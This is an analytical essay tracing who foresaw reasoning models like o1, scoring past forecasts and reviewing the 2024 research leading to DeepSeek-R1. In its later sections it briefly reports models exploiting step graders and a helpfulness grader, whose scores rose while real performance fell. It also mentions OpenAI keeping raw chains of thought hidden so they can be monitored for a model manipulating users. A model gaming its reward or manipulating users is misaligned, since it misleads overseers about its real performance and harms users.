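In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. On 22 November, Reuters reported that some researchers had warned the board about a discovery connected with a project called Q*. According to an unnamed source, a new model with vast computing resources could solve certain grade-school math problems, which made researchers optimistic about its future. Reuters could not verify this.

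The reported result was not new, since GPT-4 already solved more than 90% of the school problems in GSM8K. If people inside OpenAI were excited, it must have been about how the model had learned to solve such problems or how quickly it was improving. The report described neither, so a sensible reader could only have become somewhat more confident that OpenAI had something new in mathematical reasoning.

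Two days later Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about training language models, guessed that Q* combined Tree of Thoughts with a step grader and a lot of machine-generated training data. Yann LeCun thought it was probably OpenAI's attempt to replace token-by-token prediction with planning, and noted that the company had hired Brown to work on this. Both guesses were reasonable given the published research, but both assumed some kind of search or planning beyond ordinary text generation. The reasoning models that followed still write one token after another.

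### Four more orders of magnitude, June 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI, in June 2024, three months before o1-preview. He used the term "unhobbling" for removing whatever stops a model from using abilities it already has. He gave chain-of-thought prompting as a past example and thought inference compute could bring one of the largest future gains.

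To show how few tokens models of the time used, he converted tokens into human thinking time at about 100 tokens a minute. A few hundred tokens, the length of a typical chatbot answer, equal a few minutes of thought. Tens of thousands equal half a working day, and millions equal several months of work. At that rate, the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI later told o1-preview users to allow for equal a little over four hours.

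He then applied the ratio that Andy Jones had measured in Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more search replaced one order of magnitude of training. At that ratio, four more orders of magnitude of inference would replace about 3.3 orders of magnitude of training (4 ÷ 1.2). Aschenbrenner rounded this down to three and compared it to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner's arithmetic is correct, but he extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Jones's data covered less than three orders of magnitude of search in a simple board game, and Epoch AI later estimated that the gain for early reasoning models was equivalent to closer to one order of magnitude of training compute. Aschenbrenner was right that the gain would be large, but he probably overestimated it.

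His suggestion about training comes closer to describing o1 than any other statement discussed here. He wrote that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to notice its mistakes, make plans and search over possible solutions by itself, without another program to supply these skills.

But Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until that spring. He wrote that the essays drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", meaning talk in San Francisco. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. An outsider could have written the passage using the Hex paper and the work on self-taught reasoning, but his writing it doesn't show that an outsider would have.

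### Strawberry, July 2024

A month later Reuters reported, from an internal document and unnamed sources, that OpenAI had a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, formerly Q*. The project used a special kind of post-training, which one source compared to STaR, a 2022 method that trains a model on its own correct solutions. OpenAI wanted its models to plan ahead and do research on the internet by themselves, and had been hinting to developers that much better reasoning was close. After o1's release, the host of Sequoia Capital's podcast introduced her guests as researchers on "Project Strawberry, or o1".

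After the report, anyone who believed it could have expected claims 3 and 6 to come true within months, even without a theory of how language models reason. Expecting them at that point should not count as evidence of good judgement in 2022 or 2023.

Not everyone who knew about the project expected much from it. Brown told Latent Space about a colleague who had seen the Strawberry models and left OpenAI for a competitor after the breakthrough but before the announcement. This person thought OpenAI was making too much of the models until colleagues at the new company saw o1 and changed their whole research agenda. Brown also recalls that many OpenAI researchers were interested in reasoning and reinforcement learning because they expected to run out of training data before compute, and hoped that reinforcement learning would get more from the data they had.

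### Was everyone discussing it in 2022 and 2023?

Ruthenis remembered seeing reinforcement learning on chains of thought discussed countless times in those two years. Papers by Nye, Zelikman, Lightman and their colleagues support part of this, since all three connected written reasoning with reinforcement learning between December 2021 and May 2023.

In forum posts, A. Ray and Fabien Roger also expected developers to train models that reason in text. Ray's *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* is from August 2022, and Roger's *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* is from March 2023.

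Ruthenis is probably right that the idea was familiar to people who followed the field closely. Five texts are not countless, but most discussion of this kind takes place in comments and conversations that nobody can search years later. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning was clearly foreseeable in the first sense, that somebody described it beforehand. These texts don't settle whether a reader should have thought it likely to work, let alone by 2024. Their writers raised it as an experiment to try or a possibility to prepare for. They gave no dates or probabilities, whereas forecasting contests asked entrants for probabilities.

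### Scoring the statements

In the table, "yes" means the statement supports the claim, and "no" means it points against the claim. "Partly" means the statement is conditional, vague or missing an important element, and a dash means it doesn't address the claim. I included the proposal by Nye and colleagues for comparison.

| Statement | 1. Steps help | 2. More compute keeps helping | 3. Training on checked reasoning | 4. One stream is enough | 5. Beyond games and formal mathematics | 6. By about 2024 |
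|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | partly | partly | partly | no | yes | nearly (2025) |
| Nye and colleagues, December 2021 | yes | no | yes | partly | – | – |
| Hassabis, June 2023 | – | partly | partly | no | yes | partly |
| Brown, February and July 2023 | – | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Reuters on Q*, November 2023 | – | partly | – | – | partly | – |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly |
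| Reuters on Strawberry, July 2024 | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes |

Some of these marks are debatable. For example, Brown's statement is marked "yes" on claim 2, but it was conditional on someone finding a general method. Still, no statement gets a plain "yes" on claim 4, and the two pre-2024 statements that described a complete system were both wrong on that claim.

The two statements from 2021 each describe about half of o1. Kokotajlo expected models to run for longer before they answered, but his proposal relied on a system of many parts. Nye and colleagues proposed rewarding a single stream of reasoning for right answers, but wanted the stream to be short. An outsider who combined the two at the end of that year would have had a good description of a reasoning model. Aschenbrenner was the first in the table to combine them, and he may have drawn on gossip.

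### Remembering the hits

These statements are a biased sample, because people looked them up after o1 for having turned out well. Suppose anyone who wrote down a forecast in 2021 had a 3% chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo by luck. If 100 people wrote independent forecasts, the chance that at least one would do that well is 1 − 0.97^100, or 95%. If only five did, it is 14%. To judge how impressive a successful forecast is, we need to know how many other forecasts people made, including the forgotten ones.

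Few people wrote detailed scenarios, which counts in Kokotajlo's favour. In *What 2026 looks like*, he challenged anyone who later used its errors against him to produce their own scenario from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. The outside grading of his scenario also helps because it covers the misses as well as the hits. Many more people made passing remarks that models will one day think for longer, and nobody has counted these remarks, so finding a few good ones proves very little.

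Readers can also quote selectively from a single text. Collier read Kokotajlo his passage about making models run longer in 2025, which had stood out to her when she reread the scenario. She did not read him the passage in which the stream of consciousness ends in gibberish. A reader who saw only one of these passages would think he had predicted either o1 or its failure, depending on which one.

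Wrong forecasts rarely get this much attention. In April 2022 two researchers offered a public bet against short AI timelines, which depended partly on whether a model would score above 90% on the competition problems of MATH without a calculator. One commenter predicted that this would not happen by 2026 or even by 2030, because it would need "significant algorithmic improvements". o1 scored 94.8% in September 2024. The commenter was right that it would take a better method, but that method came at least six years earlier than they expected.

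## What forecasters with numbers expected, 2021–2025

Few of the people who described something like o1 in advance gave a probability. Others made numerical forecasts of how good AI would become at mathematics, which can be scored. These forecasts were about results, such as a test score or a medal, and did not specify how a model would achieve them.

### The MATH contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the best-known of these forecasts in 2021. His group had helped create the MATH benchmark, and he wanted to know how quickly AI would improve on it and on three other tests. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any model would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

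The record in August 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%. On the day the question resolved, Google published Minerva's score of 50.3%, far outside the forecasters' 90% range. The forecasters had expected 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Minerva beat the 2024 figure with a single attempt per problem, GPT-4 beat the 2025 figure in May 2023, and o1 reached 94.8% nine months before the 2025 deadline.

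Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. The prizes came to about $80 per person for each test, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter. But Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 score from Samotsvety, a team with a strong record, who could enter any range they liked. They gave roughly a 25% chance that the score would be above 50%.

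He concluded that progress really had been surprising, and that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. He had no recorded forecasts from them and relied mainly on his own reaction in 2021, when a forecast of 52% by 2025 had seemed high to him, and on a remark from someone who called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

The 6.9% starting point was also misleading. It came from a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, and few people had tried to beat it. One commenter pointed out that the best score on another language test, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction. That was a good reason to forecast a much wider range, but hardly a reason to put the central estimate near 50%.

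### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecast for June 2023, with a median of 73%, and published his reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022). Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, had a median of 74%, and Hypermind had 64%. The score that counted was 69.6%, which OpenAI got from GPT-4 with majority voting.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Steinhardt's work as showing that AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) systematically underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. Steinhardt and Metaculus did underestimate progress on MATH in the first year, but their forecasts for the second year were slightly too high. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows an even higher community forecast, with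 a median of 76.3%.

The second result also depended on a rule about training data. OpenAI's step grader had picked correct answers to 78.2% of the problems, but Steinhardt disqualified that score because OpenAI had trained the grader on data the contest did not allow. If he had counted it, his median would have been five points too low instead of three too high.

In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt checked the reasons behind his forecast as well as the number. He had expected the largest gain to come from a method better than voting for choosing among attempts, but under the rules this contributed nothing. He put the actual gain at 18 points. By his rough estimate, GPT-4 being larger and better trained added 11 points, fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions added 8, and its training on less mathematical text subtracted one. He had foreseen improvements in written reasoning,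 but had mostly been thinking of inference rather than training.

The eight points are a guess based on an earlier gain on GSM8K. If the guess is about right, training on checked reasoning (claim 3) was already raising scores, and even a careful forecaster had overlooked this effect.

### Adding up the known gains

Would forecasters have done better in 2022 if they had paid more attention to voting and verifiers? At the start of that June, a few weeks before Minerva, a forecaster could have known that scale had done little for MATH, since even the largest PaLM solved fewer than one problem in ten (rounded here to 10%). On GSM8K, voting had raised PaLM's score from 56.9% to 74.4%, and a verifier had raised GPT-3's by about 20 points, to 55%.

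Multiplying the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) is a better rule of thumb than adding those points to 10%, which would overestimate the gain because neither method helps much with problems a model almost never solves. Voting multiplied PaLM's odds by 2.2, and the verifier multiplied GPT-3's by 2.3.

| Basis of the forecast for June 2022 | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| Contest forecast from 2021 | 12.7% |
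| PaLM with one attempt (rounded up) | 10% |
| PaLM with voting | 20% |
| PaLM with voting and a verifier, as if their gains were separate | 36% |
| Actual result | 50.3% |

The 36% is too high because voting and a verifier choose among the same attempts, so their gains partly overlap. This forecaster would have said something like 20% or 25%, which is closer than the contest's median but only half the actual score. Most of the remaining gap came from Google's extra training on mathematical text, which multiplied the odds of a right answer on a single attempt by at least 4.5. Voting then doubled Minerva's odds, roughly in line with the rule of thumb.

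The same exercise gives a different answer when it starts from Minerva's 50%, which already includes voting. We can allow 7 points for a model about nine times larger, since that was the gain between Google's two biggest versions of Minerva. We can allow another 8 for a better method of choosing answers, a gain Steinhardt found easy to imagine because the right answer turned up among 256 attempts far more often than voting selected it. The total for June 2023 is 65%, about the same as Hypermind's median and lower than the forecasts from Steinhardt and Metaculus. By then, the better forecasters were already including techniques that use inference compute in their forecasts.

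Adding another 7 points a year for scale gives 79% for June 2025. In July 2022, the Metaculus forecast for that date was 88%. Both are well short of o1's 94.8%. To reach that score, the sum would have needed to include the gain from training a model to reason.

### The tournament's odds on an Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest in which school students write proofs for six problems over two days. The calculation above can't be extended to it, because majority voting needs short answers that can be compared, and proofs don't have them, so a forecaster had to rely much more on judgement.

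Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

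The tournament also asked about MATH scores in 2024. The superforecasters' first forecasts put the 95th percentile at 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt thought they had missed the news, possibly because they ran out of time. They later raised their forecasts, but in the final scoring they still gave the actual result a probability of only 9.3%, while the experts gave it 21.4%. The superforecasters also underestimated progress on two tests of knowledge and reading. Across all four AI questions, they gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts.

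The superforecasters missed in the same direction on all four questions. This is strong evidence that they were too pessimistic about AI, but much weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because progress in language models drove all four results. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results. If a gold medal had guaranteed the other three, the chance would have been 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The true figure is somewhere between these.

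On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters were about as accurate overall as the experts. Individual members of both groups did worse than a formula that simply extended the current trend, though for a gold medal there was hardly a trend to extend.

### A bet for one bit

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, had disagreed since November 2021 about how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest did so within the contest's time limits at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano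 later treated as exactly 16%.

Christiano offered "1 bit of epistemic credit" rather than money. This credit measures how much an observer should shift their trust from one forecaster to the other. A forecaster who gives an event a probability p is surprised by log₂(1/p) bits when it happens. An AI winning gold would surprise Christiano by 3.6 bits and Yudkowsky by 2.6, so Yudkowsky would gain one bit. An observer who had trusted them equally would then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because they had both expected that.

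| Forecaster | Date | Chance of gold by 2025 | Surprise at the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| Manifold, a play-money market | Undated, after o1's release | 45% | 1.2 bits |

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level, and Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. The Manifold market on the bet resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result.

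Christiano had warned that luck would play a part. He thought gold was twice as likely as solving the hardest problem, because one of the four contests might well have an easy set of problems. The 2025 contest did have an unusually easy set. It had only one hard problem, though that one was exceptionally hard, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). Only one other year since 2000 had at least five problems of medium difficulty or easier.

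The market price is perhaps the most informative figure in the table. A stored copy of the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, shows 45%, although its users had discussed o1 and an earlier silver-level result by DeepMind. They knew that reasoning models worked but could not tell from that how far the method would get by July 2025.

### Technique, caution or wording

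Forecasters may have missed because they ignored techniques that use inference compute, because they were cautious about AI in general, or because the questions were badly worded. Ignoring those techniques explains part of the 2022 error on MATH. But Minerva would have beaten the forecast by 21 points even without majority voting, probably more because of its training data than because it wrote out its steps.

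Forecasters were too pessimistic about language models on hard tests of knowledge and reasoning, especially before Minerva, but they do not seem to have been pessimistic about AI or technology in general. The contest's forecasters were too optimistic about one of the four tests, which measured how well image models withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. In the tournament, both groups expected faster progress in climate technology than occurred. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation, cites an earlier study of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. A commenter on Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective* used that study to argue against drawing strong conclusions from two benchmarks.

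The wording of the questions changed some results by several percentage points. The rules for MATH excluded calculators, which disqualified a GPT-4 system that scored 84.3% by running code in August 2023. Wording could decide the whole outcome for the Olympiad, because Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) required the winning system to be open source, so OpenAI's unreleased model would not have counted. Yudkowsky had seen this problem and limited his prediction to whether the capability existed. But wording does not explain the gap between the forecast of 12.7% on MATH and the actual score of 50.3%.

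### The right score for the wrong reason

A forecaster can predict the level of performance without foreseeing the method. Steinhardt's 2022 forecast for MATH was close, although he expected better selection among attempts and the official gain came from a stronger model and some training on its own solutions. Yudkowsky was right to give the gold medal a higher probability than Christiano did, but their bet allowed any method. Christiano published the terms to mark an OpenAI result on formal proofs, and said they were both optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei saying that the model did not rely on a narrow method built for the task. Wei's statement was a stronger form of claim 5 (that the gains reach beyond games and formal mathematics) than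 the bet required.

Conversely, someone in 2022 could have expected reinforcement learning on chains of thought and still doubted an Olympiad gold by 2025, because Olympiad problems take so much longer than GSM8K or MATH problems. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* gives Wei's estimate that a top human needs about 0.1 minutes for a GSM8K problem, 1 minute for a MATH problem and 100 minutes for an Olympiad problem. In mid-2022 the best systems solved about three quarters of GSM8K problems and half of MATH problems.

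A good test of whether forecasters expected the method would have been to ask them in 2022 whether the best MATH score in June 2025 would belong to a model that answers once, in a single stream of text, without a vote or a separate grader. No one asked these forecasters that question, so we can't tell from their scores whether they would have given claim 4 a probability of 5% or 50%.

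## 2024: from the last papers to o1

A forecaster could judge claim 4, that a single stream of text is enough, only from the research itself. Five papers published between December 2023 and August 2024 brought the public evidence close to o1. Most supported using graders or repeated attempts. The one closest to the recipe DeepSeek later published reported a gain of only about five points.

### Step labels without people

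OpenAI had used people to label 800,000 reasoning steps. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used a model to produce such labels. They judged a step by whether it could lead to the right answer, an idea that came from Monte Carlo tree search.

1. Take one step of a written solution to a problem with a known answer.
2. Have another model, the completer, finish the solution from that step eight times.
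3. Label the step good if at least one of the eight reaches the right answer.
4. Train a grader on these labels.

They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. The rule is lenient, since a completer with a 10% chance of reaching the right answer from a given step will succeed at least once in eight tries 57% of the time.

They then used the grader's scores as rewards to train Mistral 7B, a small open model. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved with one attempt at each.

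| Further training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a grader for whole solutions | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a grader for each step | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Reinforcement learning did better than the simpler method, which supported claim 3. Grading each step also did better than grading whole solutions. That is evidence against claim 4, but both graders were trained models, and the comparison left out the simplest reward, a program that checks the final answer. The models were also limited to 512 tokens, too few for a long chain of thought. Choosing among 256 attempts with the step grader raised the trained model's MATH score by another 10.5 points, more than twice the gain from reinforcement learning.

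### A cheaper way to learn from rewards

Two months later, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method DeepSeek later used for R1.

The usual method, PPO, trains a second network alongside the language model. This network, called the value model, looks at an unfinished solution and predicts its eventual reward. It is typically about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO does without it. The model writes a group of solutions to the same question, and each solution's score, A, is the number of standard deviations by which its reward is above or below the group's average. Training then increases this quantity, averaged over the tokens of each solution and then over the group:

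min(r × A, clip(r) × A) − β × D

Here r is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the solution. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10%. If the solution scored above average, raising the token's probability increases the first term only until that probability reaches 12%. If the solution scored below average, lowering the probability increases the term only until the probability reaches 8%. This limits how much a lucky guess can change the model in one update.

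D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy. If q is the reference copy's probability for the token divided by the updated model's, then

D = q − log q − 1

This is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how much the drift counts.

Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a model with 7 billion parameters that they had already trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions. During GRPO training, the model generated 64 solutions to each question, and a trained reward model scored them. The model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, close to GPT-4's 52.9%. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on a set of Chinese school problems that were not used in this stage of training.

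These gains were no larger than those from earlier methods, and most of the model's strength came from training on mathematical text. A reader could reasonably have seen the paper as mainly about efficiency. It also capped each solution at 1,024 tokens, which limited how well it could test whether rewards would make a model reason at length.

GRPO also turned out to suit long reasoning, as *DeepSeek-R1* explains. PPO's value model has to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is harder when the language model may later retract what it has written. PPO as usually applied also applies a small penalty for drift at every token, which can discourage long answers. But GRPO was probably not indispensable, since PPO came close to it after careful tuning in DeepSeek's own comparison on MATH.

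### Practising on ordinary text

Zelikman and colleagues' STaR method trained a model on its own correct solutions, so it needed problems with known answers. They later tried to remove this limit in *Quiet-STaR*, published in March 2024, by training on ordinary web text and judging each thought by whether it helped the model predict the text that followed.

*Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), a later attempt to reduce the computation the method requires, describes the procedure. After every token, the model writes a short hidden thought between two special markers whose meaning it learns in training. It then uses the thought to predict the following tokens, and training favours thoughts that improve the prediction. If each thought is ten tokens long, the model writes 1,000 tokens of thought for a 100-token passage.

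Zelikman and colleagues reported better results on reasoning tests that the model had not trained for. This partly supported claim 5, because it suggested that a model could practise reasoning on any subject people write about. But producing short thoughts after every word is very different from producing one long argument before an answer. The researchers suggested that a later model might learn to predict when a thought would be useful and use its computation there.

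### Ten thousand attempts, or a larger model

Two papers that summer measured what more inference compute could achieve with existing models. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown (not OpenAI's Noam Brown), Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled more and more answers to each problem. Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, kept growing as the number of attempts rose by four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in software projects, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

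If every fault had been equally hard, with a 15.9% chance per attempt, 25 attempts would have solved 99% of them. Coverage grew much more slowly because the model found some faults easy and almost never fixed others. Brown and colleagues found that a curve of this kind often fits, where k is the number of attempts:

coverage = exp(−a × k^(−b))

Fitting the curve to the two SWE-bench scores gives an a of about 1.84 and a b of about 0.21. With those values, the curve is at 39% after 25 attempts and would reach 70% after 2,500. Two points are too few to test the curve, so the 70% figure only illustrates how slowly such gains arrive.

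This was strong evidence for claim 2 on tasks where a program can check the answer, as with software tests or formal proofs. It was no evidence for claim 4, because the attempts were separate and something outside the model had to choose among them.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (August 2024), Snell and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed amount of inference compute. They compared search guided by a step grader with having the model adapt its answer to the question, for example by revising it. Which worked better depended on the question's difficulty. By choosing the method to suit the question, they used compute more than four times as efficiently as by drawing many answers and keeping the best.

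They also found that a small model with extra thinking time could beat one 14 times larger at equal total compute, but only on problems the small model already solved some of the time. A simple calculation shows why this condition matters. Counting only inference compute, the small model can make 14 attempts for each one by the large model. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one succeeds 51% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, that falls to 1.4%, and a larger model is the better use of compute. Both percentages are best cases, because they assume a checker that always picks out a correct answer.

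By the end of August 2024, a reader had good reason to expect large gains from inference compute. The most recent papers on how to get them covered sampling, grading and revising, and none reported training a model to write a chain of thought thousands of tokens long.

### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI released o1-preview two weeks later and published scores for both it and the unfinished o1. The table compares them with GPT-4o's. AIME and GPQA scores are percentages, and the GPQA scores cover only its hardest subset. Codeforces, a programming contest site, rates players on the Elo scale.

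| Test | Attempts behind the score | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | One | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024 | Majority of 64 | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Best of 1,000, chosen by a trained scorer | not given | not given | 93 |
| Codeforces rating | Up to 10 submissions per problem | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA | One | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| GPQA | Majority of 64 | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |

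The announcement's main text gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%, which differs from both figures in the appendix, and gives no reason for the difference. An AIME paper has only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. Neither the discrepancy nor the small number of problems matters much next to a gap of 65 points.

The AIME results bear most directly on claim 4. Voting over 64 attempts multiplied GPT-4o's odds of a right answer by 1.5, while with one attempt each, o1's odds were 28 times GPT-4o's. Years of work on choosing among attempts had led readers to expect such a jump, if they expected one at all, to come from a better way of choosing. On GPQA, voting added less than one point to o1's score.

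The GPQA and Codeforces results support the weak version of claim 5. o1 was the first model to beat the PhD experts OpenAI had recruited for the science questions, though it did much better in physics (92.8%) than in chemistry (64.7%). Its Codeforces rating rose from the 11th percentile of human competitors to the 89th. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes the new models' scores on its coloured-grid puzzles as modest.

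### Two curves without units

The announcement also included two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME with one attempt. One showed accuracy rising with the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with the time spent thinking. Both used a logarithmic scale for compute, and both rose smoothly, roughly as

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

On such a curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. If b were 10, going from 50% to 70% would take 100 times the compute. The line has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't pass 100%.

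The inference chart showed the curve that Epoch AI's researchers couldn't find for chain of thought in 2023. The training chart was arguably the bigger surprise, because accuracy kept rising with more training. In published attempts to train models on their own reasoning, improvement had tended to stop after two or three rounds.

OpenAI did not say how much compute any point on the charts represented, so nobody outside the company could work out b, or the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute that Jones had measured in Hex. It also left out the model's size, its training problems, the source of the rewards and the learning algorithm. It called the training "large-scale" and "highly data-efficient", but those terms give little help to anyone trying to reproduce it.

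OpenAI explained why it showed users only a summary of each chain of thought. It hoped to monitor the raw chains for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. It argued that this would work only if it did not train the chains to look acceptable, so it did not want to show them to the public. It also cited competitive advantage.

### The recipe that was enough

DeepSeek published a training recipe when it released R1 in January 2025. It trained a companion model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to write its reasoning before its answer, with no advice on how to reason.

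Fixed rules determined the rewards. A program checked the model's final answers in mathematics and ran its code on test cases. Answers in the required format earned a second reward of equal weight. DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematics problems because it had no reliable way to check them.

The next table compares this with the experiment in *DeepSeekMath* eleven months earlier.

| | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
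|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on worked solutions | 671 billion parameters, no fine-tuning |
| Source of rewards | Trained grader | Fixed rules |
| Solutions per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest solution allowed | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Result | 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH | 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME |

The two results come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. So much changed at once that the table can't show which change mattered most. But the learning algorithm was essentially the same, and its inventors had published it seven months before o1-preview.

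R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds of tokens into the thousands. DeepSeek also counted words that suggest second thoughts, such as "mistake", "however" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end. Some of that increase must reflect the longer answers. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared now and then between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a sudden change in how the model reasons, but it also doubled the length limit at step 8,200. Either way, rewards for right answers had trained the model to go back over its reasoning, a habit that models in 2023 lacked.

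Long chains also used tokens more efficiently than voting did. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and voting over 16 of its attempts barely improved that score, despite using more tokens than R1. Part of the gap comes from the underlying models, since DeepSeek's chat model was already well ahead of GPT-4o in mathematics. R1 also used more tokens on harder problems, from fewer than 7,000 on the easy ones to more than 18,000 on the hardest.

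DeepSeek says that the starting model's training data stopped in July 2024, before o1-preview was released. If so, the model could not have picked up this style from o1's answers on the web. DeepSeek also repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024. After about 10,000 updates, that model solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The method therefore worked without examples from an existing reasoning model. DeepSeek's first trials with other small models had failed to improve their AIME results, so the method did require a capable base model.

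R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and general conversation. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, about 800,000 fine-tuning samples and a final stage that also rewarded answers people would like. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%, while the AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%. So R1-Zero's simpler training was enough for nearly all of R1's mathematical ability, and the conventional methods DeepSeek added made the model more pleasant to use.

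### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

DeepSeek had tried step graders and had experience with them. Peiyi Wang, one of the two researchers whom *DeepSeek-R1* credits with showing that rewards for right answers produce long chains, was the first author of *Math-Shepherd*. The company found that labels from models could be unsatisfactory and that human labeling would not scale. Step graders helped to rank finished answers or guide a search, but in large-scale training the benefit did not justify the extra computation, and the model learned to exploit the grader.

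DeepSeek saw the same exploitation with the helpfulness grader it used in R1's last stage. As training went on, the grader's scores kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek limited such rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

DeepSeek's attempt at tree search closely followed AlphaGo. DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into marked steps, used a value model to guide the search through them, and trained both models on the solutions found. One problem was that text allows far more possible sequences than Go. A Go board has 361 points, so ten moves allow at most about 10^26 sequences, while ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^50. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, but the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model also did not keep getting better at judging half-finished arguments, whereas AlphaGo's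 successors had kept getting better at judging positions.

DeepSeek cautions that these failures do not prove the methods unworkable. One team's failed attempt is only weak evidence of that, and OpenAI may have succeeded where DeepSeek did not. R1-Zero's success is much stronger evidence that a reasoning model can do without a step grader or a search program, because one working example is enough to show it.

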